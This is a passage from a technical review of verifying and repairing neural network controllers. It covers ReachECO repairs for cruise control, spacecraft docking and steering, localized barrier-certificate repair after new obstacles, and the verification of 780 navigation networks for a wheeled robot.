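The required search depth could be a serious problem for real cars. Braking at 100 m/s² is about ten times harder than an ordinary car can brake. At 10 m/s², slowing by 20 m/s takes two seconds, or 20 decisions instead of two. Even in the experiments, starting gaps of up to 100 m required searches at least 11 steps deep. Trying 11 actions at each step was infeasible at that depth, so the team tried only full braking.

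### What the guarantees assume

Kresse and colleagues prove three results about ReachECO:

- **Soundness:** any controller it returns is safe for the stated number of steps. This assumes that the calculated boxes leave out nothing the system could do, so the equations of motion must be right. A proof for dry roads wouldn't cover ice.
- **Termination:** the procedure always ends. This assumes finitely many cells, actions, starting boxes and steps, and a solver that always finds a joint repair when one exists. Each new failure rules out the controller that caused it, and only finitely many controllers are possible. Nobody has proved this for the ACAS Xu repair loop.
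- **Completeness:** if some choice of actions for the existing cells is safe, ReachECO finds a safe controller. This assumes that the search tries every action and that the safe choice also passes the check with the enlarged boxes.

They call the exhaustive search "largely aspirational" because there can be too many actions to try. A weaker version of the completeness result only requires the search to try the actions that a safe controller would use. So if ReachECO fails to find a repair, one may still exist, using either actions it didn't try or an action that its boxes were too coarse to verify.

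### Repairs on three systems

The table gives averages for the five cruise controls, which used the stopping-distance formula and starting gaps of up to 100 m. Scores are the average reward in simulation, and their scale differs between systems.

| System | Cells changed | Verification and repair | Score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (5 controllers) | 91 | 2 s | 2,434 → 3,861 |
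| Spacecraft docking, controller 1 | 5 | 15 min | 3.07 → 3.07 |
| Spacecraft docking, controller 2 | 0 | 23 min | 2.99 → 2.99 |
| Spacecraft docking, controller 3 | 3,309 | 65 min | 3.00 → 3.06 |
| Car steering around obstacles | 39 | 42 s | not reported |

ReachECO certified every controller. Before repair, the cruise controls crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. Preventing these crashes probably accounts for nearly all of the improvement, because each crash incurs a 2,000-point penalty and loses the reward from the rest of the run. If a crashed run scores about −2,000, the other runs must have averaged about 3,880 before repair, almost the same as all runs afterwards. The repairs therefore seem to have prevented the crashes with little effect on ordinary driving. Without the stopping-distance formula, repair took 19 seconds and changed 153 cells.

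Kresse and colleagues also retrained the same cruise controls on the failures a verifier found, together with safe examples of the original behaviour. Retraining produced certified controllers in 25 seconds on average, but it changed the action in 97% of states, compared with 8% for ReachECO, and its average change was nine times ReachECO's. For ordinary ReLU controllers, retraining took about half an hour and changed the action in 48% of states, although the average change was no larger than ReachECO's. REASSURE's patches changed the action in only 1.2% of states, but the ReLU network they repaired crashed less often to begin with, and the verifier couldn't check the patched network.

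In the docking task, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that tightens as it approaches the dock, and some routes take more than 850 decisions. No entrant in a 2025 verification competition could certify the full set of starting states, and Kresse and colleagues used a larger set. Before repair, the third controller broke the speed limit in 24% of simulated runs from this larger set. The repair changed less than 0.001% of the cells but nearly doubled the size of the controller's circuit, because the circuit has to recognise each changed cell.

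The steering controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed some cells that simulated runs almost never visited. Those cells may contain rare failures that the simulations missed, or the enlarged boxes may have included states that the car can't reach. A failing box is therefore weaker evidence than a counterexample for a single network, which an engineer can confirm by running the network on it.

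All three systems have between two and four state variables. A controller like TaxiNet, which acts on camera images, is well beyond this method.

### Giving up smoothness

These controllers are piecewise constant, so the action is the same throughout a cell but can jump at its border, and any such jump violates every limit on slope. In the cruise control, for example, the action could be full braking in one cell and no braking in the next.

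The same feature makes an exact local repair possible, because each cell has a single action that can be changed without affecting any other cell. Unlike REASSURE, ReachECO doesn't have to blend its correction into the neighbouring region. The controller's circuit already compares each input with the cell borders, so a few logic gates can detect a repaired cell and add a stored correction to the output.

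The jumps don't weaken the safety proof, because the forward calculation follows the actual controller, including its jumps. They may still matter for comfort or wear. The cruise control's training reward penalises strong braking and acceleration but not sudden changes between them.

### A new obstacle and an old certificate

ReachECO determines how far back it has to intervene. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead choose a region in advance and repair only what lies inside it. Their method is for a controller that was safe until a new obstacle appeared.

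The original safety proof takes the form of a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state. B is zero or negative in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state. Outside the unsafe states, each step must also satisfy

B(next state) ≤ λ · B(current state), with λ between 0 and 1.

If λ is 0.9 and B is currently −1, the next value of B is at most −0.9. B can approach zero but never become positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. A new obstacle invalidates this argument, because B may be negative inside it.

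Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate everywhere outside. Inside, they try up to three repairs:

- Keep the controller and solve a linear program for new weights in the last layer of a neural network that represents the certificate.
- If that fails, adjust the controller's weights too.
- If that also fails, train a new controller and certificate for the box alone.

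The linear program checks the conditions only at the points of a grid. It covers the states in between by requiring a safety margin based on the Lipschitz constants of the controller, the certificate and the system, so this method needs smoothness, unlike ReachECO. A final check makes sure that the certificate's value stays within its limit whenever the system enters or leaves the box.

They added five obstacles in turn to each of four small control problems. Full retraining means training a controller and certificate for the whole state space from scratch, with a two-hour limit.

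| System | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, later obstacles | Full retraining, first obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 (textbook problem) | 68 s | about 14 s | 1,516 s |
| B2 (textbook problem) | 50 s | 54 s, then 11 s | 1,310 s |
| Mountain car | 322 s | about 29 s | 1,114 s |
| Pendulum | 932 s | 83–86 s | failed |

Local repair succeeded in all 20 cases, while full retraining succeeded in only three and failed whenever there was more than one new obstacle. Lv and colleagues report that local repair was 17.3 times as fast on average, but that average covers only the three cases where retraining succeeded, and the factor ranged from 3.5 to 26. They didn't test the obvious compromise of continuing to train the old controller and certificate on the whole state space.

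Performance fell by 16.2% on average after five obstacles. Some loss is probably unavoidable, since the system now has to steer around them.

The size of the box affected both whether repair succeeded and how long it took. By default, the box extends beyond the obstacle by twice the obstacle's width on each side. With 60% of this margin, repair of the third obstacle failed on all four systems, even when the team trained a new controller for the box. With 80%, it failed on B1 and B2. The full margin worked on all four systems in under 15 seconds, not counting the final check. Larger boxes also worked but took longer, and with 140% of the margin, the pendulum needed local retraining that took 863 seconds.

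The braking example suggests why a small box fails. Outside the box, the old controller does not respond to the new obstacle. If a car closing at 20 m/s needs 2 m to stop and the box starts 1 m before the obstacle, no controller inside the box can prevent the collision. Enlarging the box has the same effect as going back more steps in ReachECO. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a small box and enlarging it whenever repair fails.

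### Checking 780 networks and keeping two

An engineer can also respond to a counterexample by discarding the network. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, tried this with a small wheeled robot that must reach a target without a map. The robot's network takes seven laser distance readings and the target's distance and direction, then chooses between moving forward and turning 30° left or right. It has two layers of 16 ReLU neurons.

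The team trained 780 networks, 260 with each of three reinforcement learning algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO). Every network reached the target in at least 96% of training runs, so ordinary testing gave little reason to prefer one over another.

A verifier then checked six rules. Three forbid moving forward into an obstacle straight ahead, or slightly to the left or right, when the robot could turn instead. The other three forbid endless turning on the spot, either alternating between left and right or circling in one direction. Each turn is 30°, so a full circle takes 12 turns, and checking for one requires 12 linked copies of the network. The copies are easy to link because the sensors are also 30° apart, so after each turn six of the seven readings shift by one sensor and only one is new.

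The table shows how many of each algorithm's 260 networks broke the rules. The numbers in brackets count the checks that ended without an answer, nearly all because they reached the 12-hour limit.

| Violation | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three collision rules | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Alternating left and right | 260 | 145 | 214 (1) |
| Circling left | 56 (127) | 5 (70) | 26 (36) |
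| Circling right | 56 (143) | 120 (43) | 30 (32) |

Only 28 networks broke none of the collision rules, and only two of those, both trained with PPO, had no known violation of any rule. An unanswered check doesn't count as a violation, so the verifier may not have proved all six rules for both networks. One of the two would move forward only if the obstacle ahead was twice as far away as the other required, which could stop it from reaching a target close to an obstacle.

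With selection, nobody has to work out which weights caused the violation, and there is no edit that could damage behaviour that was already correct. But the team had to train and check 780 networks to find two that passed, which is practical only because the networks are tiny. Those two could also have faults that none of the six rules covers.

The violations are probably more useful for comparing training methods. Counting them across hundreds of networks gives some of the guidance on training choices that Ashmore and colleagues found lacking. PPO networks broke the collision rules least often, but PPO produced more networks that alternate endlessly between left and right than Reinforce did. Reinforce networks circled to the right far more often than to the left, although the task has no preferred direction. An engineer could respond by adding a mirror image of every training situation,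 which no single counterexample would suggest.

Each algorithm's 260 networks are not independent results, because they came from 52 random starting points, with five networks saved at different stages of training from each. The checks also determine only whether a violation exists, not how often the robot would encounter it. For circling, Amir and colleagues report violation rates of 44.8% for DDQN, 30.7% for Reinforce and 12.4% for PPO, but these rates exclude checks that gave no answer. More than half of DDQN's circling checks gave no answer, so its true rate could be between 22% and 73%. PPO's could be between 11% and 24%, so it isn't certain that PPO is better than DDQN on this measure.

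A falsifier would be faster than a verifier but could distort the comparison. In the collision checks, a gradient-based search found 1,421 violations, while the verifier found 2,126. A falsifier also could not have certified any of the remaining networks.

Amir and colleagues also looked for networks that obeyed a circling rule at one stage of training and broke it later. They found 21 such cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO. An engineer who finds a violation in a finished network could therefore check versions saved earlier in training before attempting a repair.
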